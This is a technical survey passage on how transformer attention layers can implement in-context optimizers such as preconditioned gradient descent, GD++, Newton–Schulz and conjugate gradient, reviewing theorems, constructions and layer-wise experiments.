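Ahn and colleagues proved what the best weights are for a single linear attention layer with one head. They assumed noiseless labels, inputs drawn from a Gaussian with covariance Σ, and a hidden w drawn from a standard Gaussian. The expected squared error on the query then has a global minimum at one step of preconditioned gradient descent. If v_1, …, v_d are the variances of the inputs along the eigenvectors of Σ, the matrix A has the same eigenvectors and the eigenvalues

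n / ((n + 1)v_i + v_1 + … + v_d).

With many examples, this approaches 1/v_i, so A approaches Σ⁻¹. With few examples, the sum of variances in the denominator keeps A from amplifying low-variance directions as much as Σ⁻¹ would. For 20 examples and five directions with variances 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, Σ⁻¹ would amplify the weakest direction 16 times as much as the strongest, but the optimal A amplifies it only about five times as much. Ahn and colleagues compare the extra term to a regularizer, since it guards against prompts whose S is far from its average.

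When all the variances are 1, A is n/(n + d + 1) times the identity, so the layer takes a plain gradient step. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, found the same optimum for a layer that has to output w itself. By their calculation, a step with A = aI leaves, on average, a fraction 1 − 2a + a²(n + d + 1)/n of the squared error. The minimum, at a = n/(n + d + 1), is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1).

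For Garg and colleagues' task in 20 dimensions, the best single gradient step with 40 examples leaves 34 percent of the error, while their trained 12-layer transformer left 0.06 percent. One step would need 2,079 examples to leave only 1 percent. So the theorem identifies what one layer learns, but deep models like theirs must be doing far more than one gradient step.

Training also might not reach a global minimum. According to Ahn and colleagues, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that gradient descent reaches it for a single linear attention layer. Their proof uses gradient flow, the limit of very small training steps, and, according to Huang and colleagues, a particular symmetric random scheme for the starting weights. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) also characterized the minimum for one linear attention layer, under a different data distribution, and again found that it implements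 a step of gradient descent.

A version of the result also holds for one form of nonlinear attention. Ahn and colleagues replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and assumed standard Gaussian inputs and weights. They found an optimum of the same form, with a larger step size, after fixing one row of the key–query matrix at zero.

### Several layers

Much less is known about deeper networks, and the theorems restrict the weights in advance. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues fixed every block except A_1 and A_2, required both to be symmetric, and drew inputs and hidden weights from standard Gaussians. Under these conditions, some global minimum has diagonal A_1 and A_2, which means the network runs gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate. Ahn and colleagues call these step sizes adaptive, but they are adapted to the training distribution,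 whereas Adagrad, the optimizer used for comparison, adjusts its step sizes to each problem.

For any number of layers, the paper kept the same restriction on the weights but drew inputs with covariance Σ and the hidden w with covariance Σ⁻¹. This is an isotropic regression problem distorted by a linear map, and Σ⁻¹ undoes the distortion. The paper proved that among the settings A_ℓ = a_ℓΣ⁻¹ there are points where the gradient of the training loss is arbitrarily small. These points could be minima, but the theorem doesn't establish this, and the paper also proved that the loss can have several critical points.

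Their experiment fills part of this gap. They trained three layers with 20 examples in five dimensions, using the variances 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 from the example above. Over five runs, each with a new rotation of Σ, the loss fell almost to zero. The learned matrices approached multiples of Σ⁻¹ and stayed far from multiples of the identity, so the networks had not learned plain gradient descent. But the experiment kept the theorem's restriction on the weights, so it could only show which preconditioner the networks would learn, not whether they would learn preconditioned gradient descent rather than something else. Without the restriction, von Oswald and colleagues' deeper networks generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, because they also transformed the inputs.

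Ahn and colleagues describe the Σ⁻¹ solution as reminiscent of Newton's method, but the resemblance is limited. Newton's method would use the inverse of S for the current prompt, whereas Σ⁻¹ reflects only the average prompt. With 20 examples in five dimensions, a standard random-matrix estimate, (1 ± √(d/n))², puts the eigenvalues of S/n between about 0.25 and 2.25 even after Σ⁻¹ has removed the distortion. That leaves a condition number of about 9, which Newton's method would reduce to 1. A fixed preconditioner can therefore fall well short of Newton's method on short prompts, even if it resembles it on long ones.

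### Looped models

A looped transformer applies the same layer L times, just as a textbook optimizer repeats one update rule, so there is only one matrix A to analyse.

Gatmiry and colleagues proved in 2024 that training a looped linear transformer can lead to multi-step gradient descent on in-context regression. As Huang and colleagues point out, the guarantee is weak. It shows only that training reduces the loss to about d^{5/2}·L·4^L/√n. A single layer taking one gradient step achieves a loss of about d²/n, which is smaller for every n, d and L. With 20 dimensions, 1,000 examples and three loops, and ignoring constant factors, the guarantee allows a loss of about 11,000, compared with 20 for always predicting zero. The trained model may have been much better than the proof guarantees.

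Huang and colleagues tightened the analysis by estimating more precisely how far S deviates from its average. They assumed linear attention, n larger than d by at least logarithmic factors, a number of loops proportional to log d and an initial A of bounded size. Under these assumptions, gradient flow on A reduces the loss to about (L²d log²d/n)^L. Once n exceeds L²d log²d, this bound shrinks exponentially with the number of loops, and with two or more loops it is better than the single layer's. This is the clearest theoretical evidence so far that training on the prediction error alone can produce many gradient steps, though only in a network whose architecture already makes it repeat one update.

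Their main theorem concerns a different way of reusing a layer, in which the model writes each intermediate w into the prompt as a new token and then runs again. The model learns this procedure too when trained by gradient flow from weights with most blocks set to zero, but it does so by imitating the correct gradient descent iterates, which are included in the training data. The trained model also works on inputs with a different covariance, as long as all its eigenvalues lie safely between 0 and 2/η. Gradient descent with step size η converges on long prompts in the same range.

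A looped network can also diverge if its step size is too large. Von Oswald and colleagues repeatedly applied a layer trained to take one step. Its predictions quickly diverged, as did those of gradient descent with the step size that was best for a single step. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, both the layer and gradient descent reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps.

Repeating one A also rules out the Chebyshev trick of varying the step size across layers, but Ott found that training can partly get around this. He analysed a two-loop model in two dimensions. The best A is diagonal for prompts with fewer than 15 examples, but from 15 on it gains a skew-symmetric part, so it rotates the gradient as well as scaling it.

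The two-example prompt shows why a rotation can help. The eigenvalues of S are 9 and 1, and no single step size removes both errors in two steps. A looped model can remove both if A/n has 1/5 in both diagonal entries, 4/15 in the upper right and −4/15 in the lower left. The first loop gives (2.07, −2.2), which is worse than the starting point, and the second gives exactly (1, 1). The same A works for any two-dimensional prompt with these eigenvalues, regardless of the eigenvectors' directions. A network with two different layers could get the same result with step sizes of 1/9 and 1. The preconditioner is still fixed, so an unusual A in a looped model's weights is not by itself a sign that the model computes anything like an inverse from the prompt.

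### Momentum and conjugate gradient

Momentum needs to know the previous move, which the layers described so far do not store. Dutta and Sra add a memory register R_ℓ that carries attention outputs from one layer to the next. With Z_ℓ for the matrix of all tokens at layer ℓ, their update is

- R_ℓ = Attention(Z_ℓ) + γ_ℓ R_{ℓ−1}
- Z_{ℓ+1} = Z_ℓ + (α_ℓ/n) R_ℓ

The attention output acts as the negative gradient, and R_ℓ acts as the search direction. A second version gives each layer its own register and sums all past outputs with trained weights, so it covers any method that combines past gradients linearly.

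An ordinary transformer could implement momentum in much the same way without a register, though it would need some extra width. A spare coordinate in each token can hold the last change to its label slot, and an MLP can add a multiple of that change before the next attention layer.

Dutta and Sra state in their first theorem that the register also lets the network run conjugate gradient. The two updates have the same form as conjugate gradient's, but the proof treats α_ℓ and γ_ℓ as parameters already set to the right values, and the network doesn't recompute them for each problem. If we store the coefficients that conjugate gradient uses on the two-example prompt, the network also takes two steps to solve any other prompt whose S has eigenvalues 9 and 1. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the same two steps multiply the error in the direction with eigenvalue 4 by −5/3, whereas conjugate gradient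 still finishes in two steps.

A network built only from linear attention cannot run conjugate gradient exactly, whatever its weights and with or without such registers. Each layer computes a polynomial of its input, so the whole stack computes a polynomial of the prompt. Conjugate gradient's first estimate is b multiplied by (b·b)/(b·Sb), where b = Xᵀy, and that ratio is not a polynomial. A linear-attention network can approximate the estimate over a limited range of prompts, but computing it exactly requires a component that divides, such as softmax or layer normalization.

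Dutta and Sra trained four-layer networks on prompts with 20 examples in five dimensions. The inputs had variances 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 along randomly rotated axes, and the covariance of the hidden w was the inverse of the inputs' covariance. With A_ℓ fixed at the identity, the network was competitive with conjugate gradient despite using the same coefficients for every prompt. With trained A_ℓ, it often did better on new prompts from the same distribution.

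The register cannot explain that advantage. With A_ℓ = I, the network searches the same Krylov subspace as conjugate gradient, so it cannot beat conjugate gradient on the prompt's own inputs. The trained matrices add information about the covariance that all the prompts share. Conjugate gradient preconditioned with Σ⁻¹ would be a fairer comparison. The comparisons with ordinary momentum and Nesterov's accelerated method are also uneven, because those methods used hand-picked constant coefficients, while the network's could change from layer to layer.

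Dutta and Sra also report that networks trained on small batches beat conjugate gradient by a wide margin. For batches of ten prompts, they measured this on the training data. Coefficients fitted to ten prompts can exploit those prompts' eigenvalues, so the result is weak evidence of how the networks would do on new prompts. Dutta and Sra warn that learned coefficients can overfit when batches are very small.

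The trained model therefore runs a tuned momentum method, with a fixed preconditioner when A_ℓ is trained. Its behaviour near the last step fits this. In five dimensions, conjugate gradient finishes at step five, and a five-layer network kept up with it only for the first four steps. In ten dimensions, where conjugate gradient needs more than seven steps, a seven-layer network stayed close throughout.

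The benefit of the memory is less clear, because ordinary layers with Chebyshev step sizes can do as well as momentum at the output. Momentum reaches a good estimate at every layer, which would matter if the estimate were needed before the final layer, or if an observer wanted to tell the two methods apart from intermediate layers.

### Classification

For yes-or-no labels, softmax attention turns out to be the natural fit. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* uses the exponential loss, the average of exp(−θ·z_i), where θ is the classifier's weight vector and z_i is the input x_i multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. The prompt includes an extra token that holds the current θ. Let this token attend to the examples with scores −θ·z_i and values z_i. The attention output is then

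Σ_i z_i exp(−θ·z_i) / Σ_i exp(−θ·z_i).

The numerator is −n times the gradient of the loss and the denominator is n times the loss, so the output is the negative gradient divided by the loss. One softmax head therefore takes an exact step of normalized gradient descent.

Suppose z_1 = (3, 0), z_2 = (0, 1) and θ = (1, 0). The first example is already well classified, so it receives a weight of 0.05, and the layer moves θ in the direction (0.14, 0.95). Plain gradient descent would move θ in the same direction but about half as far, and its steps would keep shrinking as the loss fell. Dividing by the loss keeps the steps from shrinking this way. It also gives softmax attention a step size computed from the prompt, which the linear constructions lack. Because this step size is a single number, it does not correct for ill-conditioning as a matrix could.

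Such a layer learns the normalized step even when it is trained to imitate a plain one. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs with equal variance σ² in all directions, random unit vectors for both the starting θ and the true classifier, at least on the order of d² examples, and training that starts from zero weights. Under these conditions, only two numbers in the weights change, a step size and a scale for the inputs.

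The paper takes this as a sign that transformers can discover algorithms different from the one supervising them. A simpler explanation is that softmax attention cannot switch off its normalization, so training settles on the closest algorithm to the supervising one that the layer can carry out. With that many examples and a random starting θ in high dimension, the loss is close to e^{σ²/2} on almost every training prompt. Dividing by this near-constant hardly matters, because a larger step size compensates, and the learned step size is larger by about that factor. The two algorithms differ noticeably only on later steps, when the loss has fallen.

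Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied multi-class classification with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models. They assumed that gradient descent starts from zero weights and that inputs have length one. A linear attention layer can again take a plain gradient step. A softmax layer can take a kernel gradient step, which replaces the dot product x_i·x_query with a similarity that falls off with the distance between the two inputs. The layer's weights set how fast it falls off, and the normalization acts as a step size that shrinks when many examples lie near the query.

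They trained one-layer models on five classes with 100 examples in five dimensions, and compared them with these formulas on 512 prompts. The softmax model's loss, entropy and probability for the correct class almost equalled those of the kernel step with two fitted constants. In some training runs, the model instead learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their labels. When they removed the variable step size but tuned the kernel's width, accuracy stayed essentially the same and only the model's confidence got worse, so the width matters more for accuracy than the variable step size does.

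Calling this layer an optimizer is partly a choice of words. Its step size depends on the query, so no single step fits one classifier for all queries. The same formula also describes kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts a weighted average of the labels of nearby examples. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their own regression layer can also be described as kernel smoothing, and argue that this view breaks down only in deeper networks, where each layer corrects the errors left by the one before.

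## Can attention layers run Newton-like or quasi-Newton methods?

The constructions in the previous section change only the tokens' label slots and leave the inputs x_i fixed, so any preconditioner has to come from the weights. A Newton-like method computes its preconditioner from the prompt, and a linear attention layer can do this if it changes the inputs as well as the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained multi-layer networks did this. They named the method GD++, and with two tuned numbers per layer it matched a five-layer network almost perfectly.

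### GD++

Let S_ℓ be the matrix S calculated from the inputs as they stand at layer ℓ, and let b_ℓ be the sum of the current inputs, each multiplied by its current label. A GD++ layer makes two changes to every token at once:

- x_i becomes x_i − γ_ℓ S_ℓ x_i
- y_i becomes y_i − η_ℓ (b_ℓ·x_i)

The second line is the gradient step from before. The same updates apply to the query token, whose label slot again ends up holding the negative of the prediction. A single head can make both updates. Its weights are the same as for the plain gradient step, except that the values now also include the input, which the projection matrix multiplies by −γ.

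The two-example prompt has inputs (3, 0) and (0, 1), labels 3 and 1, and an S with entries 9 and 1. Let the first layer use γ = 1/13 and leave the labels alone. The inputs become (12/13, 0) and (0, 12/13), which have the same length, and the query (1, 2) becomes (4/13, 24/13). The new S is a multiple of the identity, so one gradient step now solves the problem. With η = 169/144, the second layer predicts

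(169/144) × (3 × 48/169 + 1 × 288/169) = 3,

which is the correct answer. The same two layers also work if the entries of S change places, whereas the fixed preconditioner with entries 1/9 and 1 diverged on that prompt.

Rewriting the inputs amounts to preconditioning the gradient. Suppose the layers so far have multiplied the original inputs by a matrix M_ℓ, which is a polynomial in S. The label update then changes the estimate as follows:

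w_{ℓ+1} = w_ℓ + η_ℓ M_ℓ² (b − Sw_ℓ).

This is gradient descent with the preconditioner η_ℓ M_ℓ², which depends on the prompt. As S_ℓ approaches a multiple of the identity, M_ℓ² approaches a multiple of Newton's preconditioner, S⁻¹.

The theorems by Ahn and colleagues in the previous section set to zero the block of weights that would rewrite the inputs, so they cover only fixed preconditioners. Another of their theorems about deep networks leaves that block free and so covers updates like GD++, but it doesn't establish how fast those updates converge.

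### Why GD++ converges quickly

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that GD++ can solve least squares to accuracy ε in O(log κ + log log 1/ε) layers, where κ is the condition number of S. In the proof, every layer except the last only rewrites the inputs, and the last takes a single gradient step.

To see why this is fast, follow one singular value σ of X. The corresponding eigenvalue of S is σ², so a rewriting turns σ into σ − γσ³. The proof sets γ to one third of 1/σ_max². If we measure every singular value relative to the largest, the rule becomes

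σ ← σ − σ³/3.

This reduces the largest singular value from 1 to 2/3, so we multiply everything by 3/2 to bring it back to 1. The table starts from κ(X) = 10, so κ(S) = 100 and the smallest singular value is 0.1. The last column assumes that every layer also takes a gradient step, with a step size that removes the error along the largest singular value. As before, we measure the error in the predictions on the prompt's own inputs.

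| Layers | Largest over smallest singular value | Largest fraction of error left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 6.69 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 1.035 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.0017 | 0.0069 |
| 9 | 1.0000045 | 0.000024 |
| 10 | 1.00000000003 | 0.0000000002 |

In the first few layers, σ³ is negligible for the smallest singular value, so each layer multiplies its ratio to the largest by about 3/2. This phase accounts for the log κ term. Near the end, if σ = 1 − δ, the next value is about 1 − 1.5δ². Each layer roughly squares the distance from 1, which gives the log log 1/ε term. Ten layers bring the error below a millionth. For a problem with this κ, Newton–Schulz also needs ten steps, while gradient descent needs 691.

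Instead of rescaling, the network can multiply γ by 9/4 at each successive layer, but then each layer needs different weights. If a looped model repeats σ ← σ − σ³/3 without rescaling, the ratio is still 3.7 after eight loops. To converge quadratically at the end, it would need another component, such as an MLP, to restore the scale.

The weights also have to suit the largest eigenvalue in the prompt. If S has an eigenvalue of exactly 1/γ, the rewriting sets the inputs' component in that direction to zero, and later layers cannot recover it. Von Oswald and colleagues calculated that condition numbers would explode for γ above 0.1, and they found that a two-loop network trained on 25-example prompts had a γ of 0.099.

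That γ is larger than the one in the proof. Across 10,000 such prompts, the eigenvalues of S ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, a ratio of about 80. The trained γ reduces this ratio to about 16, while the proof's γ would reduce it only to 36. The proof's γ keeps the eigenvalues in order so that the rewriting can be repeated many times. A two-loop network benefits from only one rewriting, so its γ can push the largest eigenvalues below the middle ones.

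Depth experiments by Vladymyrov and colleagues suggest that training can find settings for many layers too. They trained separate GD++ networks with one to seven layers on noiseless prompts with 20 examples in ten dimensions. The loss fell from 1.77 with one layer to 0.34 with two, 0.019 with three, 0.0001 with four and about 3 × 10⁻¹² with seven, a total reduction by a factor of several hundred billion. For networks that only update labels, a random-matrix estimate for large prompts with this ratio of examples to dimensions puts the smallest possible error after L layers at 1/(2^{L+1} − 1) of its starting value. Going from one layer to seven would reduce that minimum by a factor of only 85.

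Networks with unrestricted attention matrices did about as well as GD++ on these noiseless prompts, but much better when the noise level varied from prompt to prompt. With seven layers and noise levels between 0 and 5, the unrestricted network had an excess loss of 0.047, compared with 0.344 for GD++, which was close to ridge regression with one constant penalty. The unrestricted network can adapt to the noise because it can mix labels into the inputs and rescale the labels by an amount that depends on their total size.

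These extra terms complicate the linearity test described earlier. GD++ is linear in the labels because M_ℓ depends only on the inputs, but the unrestricted networks need not be linear, even though they do not run conjugate gradient. A violation of the sum rule could therefore come from noise adaptation rather than conjugate gradient.

### Counting degrees

We can explain the speed with the polynomial p, which gives the fraction of error left along each eigenvector. A layer that updates only the labels multiplies p by one factor of the form 1 − ηλ, raising the degree of p by one.

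When the layer also rewrites the inputs, the degree can roughly triple, because the keys, queries and values all come from the current inputs and S_ℓx_i multiplies the three together. If the current inputs contain powers of X up to r, the new ones contain powers up to 3r. After L layers of GD++, p has degree 1 + 3 + … + 3^{L−1}, which equals (3^L − 1)/2.

| Layers or steps | Labels only | GD++ | Newton–Schulz from ηI |
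|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 121 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 29,524 | 1,024 |

Several papers compare GD++ with a truncated series for S⁻¹, but each additional term in that series raises the highest power of S by only one. The power grows faster in GD++ because each layer recalculates S from inputs that earlier layers have already changed.

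No network of L linear attention layers can reach a higher power of S than GD++. Each layer is a cubic polynomial of its input, so the output has degree at most 3^L in the numbers in the prompt. A prediction that contains S^m b·x_query has degree 2m + 3, so m is at most (3^L − 3)/2, which GD++ attains. In our example with κ(S) = 100, the Chebyshev bound requires degree 73 for an error of one millionth. Label-only layers with fixed step sizes would need 73 layers, while GD++ would need at least five.

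A high degree makes fast convergence possible but does not guarantee it, because the coefficients also matter. GD++ has 29 times the degree of Newton–Schulz after ten layers, yet its remaining error after seven layers is slightly higher (0.10 against 0.077).

Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, use a similar count to interpret trained linear attention networks. The networks had one to six layers, and their outputs fell between those of Newton–Schulz and its third-order variant, which cubes the error matrix at each step. Given a symmetric matrix, linear attention can reach its 3rd power after one layer and its 9th after two. Starting from a multiple of that matrix, Newton–Schulz reaches the 3rd and 7th powers after one and two steps, and the third-order method reaches the 5th and 17th. These powers fit the results, but they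 don't show which polynomial the networks computed.

A linear attention network must therefore transform its inputs x_i to run the faster methods. Without this transformation, the number of layers it needs grows at least as fast as √κ(S), however well training tunes the step sizes. The network can keep the original inputs and store a transformed copy in spare coordinates, so an investigator should look for any slot whose content depends on x_i and S but not on the labels. Softmax, layer normalization and MLPs are not polynomials, so the exact limits don't apply to networks that contain them.

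### Newton–Schulz in attention layers

Newton–Schulz iteration updates a matrix M, which seems to require d² numbers of storage. Fu and colleagues avoid this by never storing M in one place. In their construction, the token for example i holds x_i in one slot and Mx_i in another, so the width grows only in proportion to d. One layer then performs one Newton–Schulz step:

1. Attention uses Mx_j as both key and value and −½x_i as the query, ignoring constants that cancel. Summing over the examples adds −½MSMx_i to the second slot.
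2. An MLP doubles that slot, which now holds (2M − MSM)x_i.

The first three layers compute αSx_i, because the iteration starts from M = αS. The last five collect the labels, form the weight vector and take its dot product with the query. Running k steps takes k + 8 layers in total.

The Newton layers use ReLU attention instead of softmax attention. Two heads with opposite scores are meant to reproduce the dot product z together. As printed, the two heads have the same value matrix, so they compute ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which is |z|. Reversing the sign of the second head's values fixes this.

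The Newton layers also use full attention, so every example's token attends to all the others. Fu and colleagues' trained models use causal attention, as GPT-2 does, where position t cannot attend to later positions. With causal attention, each token would hold M_t x_t for its own matrix M_t, and attention would add up terms from different iterations. Fu and colleagues sketch an extension for prompts with many more examples than dimensions, but leave its error analysis open. That analysis is hardest for the first d examples, which make up half of a prompt with 40 examples in 20 dimensions. The analysis of GD++ has the same gap because it also assumes full attention.

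The layer counts also suggest that the construction does not describe those models. It can fit only four Newton–Schulz steps into 12 layers, whereas Fu and colleagues matched a trained 12-layer network to about 21 steps. In our example with κ(S) = 100, starting from αS takes 17 steps, or 25 layers.

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) gave an earlier construction, based on a general-purpose template, that took 13 layers for each Newton–Schulz step. Giannou and colleagues later reduced this to two linear attention layers per step for an arbitrary matrix and one for a symmetric matrix such as S. Their network solves linear regression with T steps in T + 3 layers, at width 4d + 3, but its input has to include copies of the identity matrix alongside the examples.

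*AlgoFormer* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) runs the iteration in a loop. One layer prepares the tokens, a second repeats once per Newton–Schulz step, and two more produce the prediction, so the network needs only four sets of weights for any number of steps. A loop suits Newton–Schulz better than GD++ because the update 2M − MSM has the same coefficients at every step. The construction keeps the softmax, which makes each step approximate, but the error can be made arbitrarily small without enlarging the network. *AlgoFormer* also leaves a causal version for future work.

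Training does not necessarily produce the algorithm the architecture was designed for. On noiseless regression, Gao and colleagues' trained model had lower error than both gradient descent and Newton–Schulz in the early iterations. Its error then levelled off at about 0.001, while the error of Newton–Schulz dropped abruptly to machine precision.

### Newton's method for logistic regression

For least squares, the Hessian is S at every w, so one inversion is enough. In logistic regression the Hessian changes with w, and Newton's method has to invert a new matrix at each step. Giannou and colleagues construct a network that does this for the logistic loss with a penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖². The Hessian is

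H = (1/n)XᵀDX + μI,

where D is diagonal with entries p_i(1 − p_i), and p_i is the probability that the current classifier gives to the wrong label for example i.

Their network runs damped Newton, which shortens the early steps to prevent overshooting. With g as the gradient, the update is

w ← w − [2√μ/(2√μ + λ)] H⁻¹g, where λ² = gᵀH⁻¹g.

MLPs approximate the probabilities and the entries of D, and linear attention combines them into the gradient and Hessian. Then k Newton–Schulz steps invert the Hessian, using two layers each. More MLPs approximate the damping factor, and the remaining layers assemble the update. One Newton step takes 11 + 2k layers, where k grows with log κ(H) and doubly logarithmically with the required accuracy.

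Each approximation adds error. The inversion can magnify errors in the Hessian, but the penalty limits this because it keeps every eigenvalue of H at or above μ. The damping factor is a bigger problem because it contains a square root, which is infinitely steep at zero, and λ² approaches zero as the method converges. An error of size ε in λ² can therefore become an error of size √ε in the damping factor.

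These errors don't accumulate without limit. Giannou and colleagues prove that while λ is large, each step lowers the loss by at least a constant amount. Once λ is below 1/6, its next value is at most a constant times λ² plus a small error term. The network therefore converges quadratically until its approximation error prevents further improvement.

For an error of ε per step, the construction's width grows as 1/ε⁴, and the guaranteed bound on the distance from the optimum is proportional to √ε. Halving that bound therefore requires 256 times the width. The construction proves that a network can express damped Newton, but networks of ordinary size could not use it to run the method accurately.

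In their experiment, small networks trained to output Newton's solution came close to it in far fewer layers than the construction needs. The comparison allowed 13 layers per Newton step, enough for only one Newton–Schulz step in the inversion. Because the networks were trained only on the final solution, the result shows that fewer layers can approximate it, but not how they compute it.

### First-order or second-order?

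Researchers classify GD++ in different ways. Von Oswald and colleagues present it as a variant of gradient descent with a curvature correction. Dutta and Sra call it a quasi-Newton method. Vladymyrov and colleagues say that linear transformers in general run a variant of preconditioned gradient descent, then prove that GD++ is a second-order algorithm. Fu and colleagues argue that transformers do not run gradient descent, and cite the theorem about GD++ as support.

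"Preconditioned gradient descent" accurately describes a single label update in GD++, which multiplies the gradient by η_ℓM_ℓ². Newton's method has the same form, with S⁻¹ in place of η_ℓM_ℓ², so this name doesn't distinguish the two. "Second-order" accurately describes the source of the preconditioner and the convergence rate. GD++ computes M_ℓ from the prompt's own Hessian, and M_ℓ² approaches a multiple of that Hessian's inverse. A network that stores Σ⁻¹ in its weights is not second-order in this sense.

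Optimization theory usually defines a first-order method as one that gets information about the problem only through gradients, and measures its efficiency by how many gradients it needs. Fu and colleagues cite such lower bounds to argue that gradient-based methods cannot match a Newton-like rate. GD++ is consistent with these bounds because each layer multiplies all the inputs by S_ℓ at once, and the next layer builds on the results. A method that used one gradient per step could reproduce the estimate of a ten-layer GD++ network, but would need 29,524 steps.

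In least squares, moving w by x_i changes the gradient by exactly Sx_i, so a solver could compute this product by subtracting two gradients. The use of second derivatives therefore doesn't clearly separate first-order from second-order methods here. For attention layers, it is more informative to ask how many powers of S each layer can add and whether the preconditioner changes with the prompt.

GD++ is quasi-Newton only in the loose sense that it approximates the inverse Hessian without inverting the Hessian directly. Unlike BFGS, which uses the gradients along its path, GD++ builds M_ℓ from the inputs alone, so the labels don't affect it.

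### BFGS

No one seems to have explicitly constructed BFGS or L-BFGS in attention layers. Fu and colleagues plot both for comparison, but their theorem covers only Newton–Schulz.

The BFGS update indicates what such a construction would have to store. Let s be the latest change in w and g the resulting change in the gradient. In the form given by *A Stochastic Quasi-Newton Method with Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient* (2019), the estimate H of the inverse Hessian becomes

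(I − sgᵀ/gᵀs) H (I − gsᵀ/gᵀs) + ssᵀ/gᵀs.

Fu and colleagues' storage method could also work here, with each token holding Hx_i instead of the whole matrix, along with copies of w, s and the gradient. Since g = Ss for least squares, attention could compute g as the sum of (x_i·s)x_i, and Hg as the sum of (x_i·s)Hx_i. The network would then have to multiply these vectors and divide by gᵀs. Linear attention cannot divide, so the construction would need softmax, layer normalization or an MLP that approximates division. None of this looks impossible, but each BFGS step would probably take several layers.

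L-BFGS would replace H with the last m pairs of s and g, which take up 2md numbers in each token if every token holds a copy. The standard procedure for applying them to a gradient goes through the pairs one at a time, first backwards and then forwards, so a larger m would also require more depth. Dutta and Sra's memory registers hold past gradient information of this kind, but the network combines it with coefficients fixed in training, whereas BFGS calculates its coefficients from the prompt. Dutta and Sra expect their architecture to support richer algorithms, but leave open which ones.

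The closest existing construction is *NLAFormer* (2025), which uses softmax attention to approximate one iteration of conjugate gradient. It uses a second head to cancel the constant that the softmax adds, as von Oswald and colleagues did for gradient descent. Conjugate gradient and BFGS produce the same estimates on least squares under the conditions given earlier, so a network that repeats this iteration can follow the path of BFGS, up to approximation error, without storing the matrix that BFGS maintains.

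An explicit BFGS construction would also be little faster. Each BFGS step adds one power of S, as does a layer that updates only labels, so its advantage over such layers is better coefficients. GD++ can triple the degree of the polynomial in S in one layer, without storing past steps or dividing.

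## What do the layer-by-layer errors of trained transformers show?

The constructions so far show what attention layers can express. To find out what an ordinary transformer learns, Fu and colleagues took a prediction from every layer of a trained model and compared the sequence with the iterates of known solvers. They concluded that the model approximates a second-order method such as Newton–Schulz rather than gradient descent.

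Their model is a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 8 heads per layer. They trained it on Garg and colleagues' task, with noiseless labels, up to 40 examples, and 20-dimensional inputs with identity covariance. The model predicts each label from the examples before it, so one prompt tests every number of examples from 1 to 40. After training, they froze the model and fitted a new linear readout to each layer's activations. This gave 12 sets of predictions, which they treated as successive iterates.

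### Matching layers to steps

Fu and colleagues use two measures of similarity. Similarity of errors is the cosine between two vectors, one listing the model's errors after 1, 2, …, 40 examples and the other listing the errors of a solver stopped after k steps. Similarity of induced weights is the cosine between the solver's weight vector w and the weight vector implied by the model's answers to many queries. Both measures are averaged over many prompts, and a value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way.

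The best-matching number of steps for a layer is the k with the highest similarity. If the model and a solver converge at the same rate, this number should rise by a constant amount per layer.

The table below gives values from their heatmaps for the similarity of errors. Each cell shows the smallest number of steps that reaches the layer's highest similarity, followed by that similarity. For gradient descent, the heatmap covers only one step and multiples of 50.

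| Layer | Newton–Schulz | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.937) | 1 (0.870) |
| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 2 (0.923) | 50 (0.831) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 4 (0.930) | 50 (0.905) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 7 (0.957) | 50 (0.946) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | 12 (0.982) | about 200 (0.974) |
| 8 | 16 (0.988) | 24 (0.990) | 400 (0.982) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 37 (0.994) | 900 (0.986) |
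| 12 | 21 (0.994) | 36 (0.994) | 1,250 (0.987) |

From layer 3 to layer 9, the number of Newton–Schulz steps that best matches the transformer's error rises by 18, or three per layer. The matching number of gradient descent steps multiplies from layer to layer. Some single layers make as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps, so the layers cannot each be taking one plain gradient step.

Fu and colleagues ran the same analysis on a 10-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads tokens in order and keeps a fixed-size memory. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and a readout from the first layer did as well as the full network. So fitting a new readout to each layer does not by itself make predictions improve with depth. The LSTM's errors most resembled those of online gradient descent, which updates its estimate on one example at a time. The similarity was 0.954,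 against 0.806 for the transformer. When the query repeated an input from the prompt, the LSTM did better on recent inputs than on early ones, as online gradient descent does.

### How much a high similarity means

In the summary comparison, the transformer has an error similarity of 0.991 with Newton–Schulz and 0.957 with gradient descent. Much of this gap depends on when gradient descent stops. In the heatmap, gradient descent's similarity to the last layer is 0.938 after 50 steps and 0.961 after 100, so the 0.957 above would fit a run of just under 100 steps. After 1,250 steps, the gap shrinks to 0.994 for Newton–Schulz against 0.987 for gradient descent.

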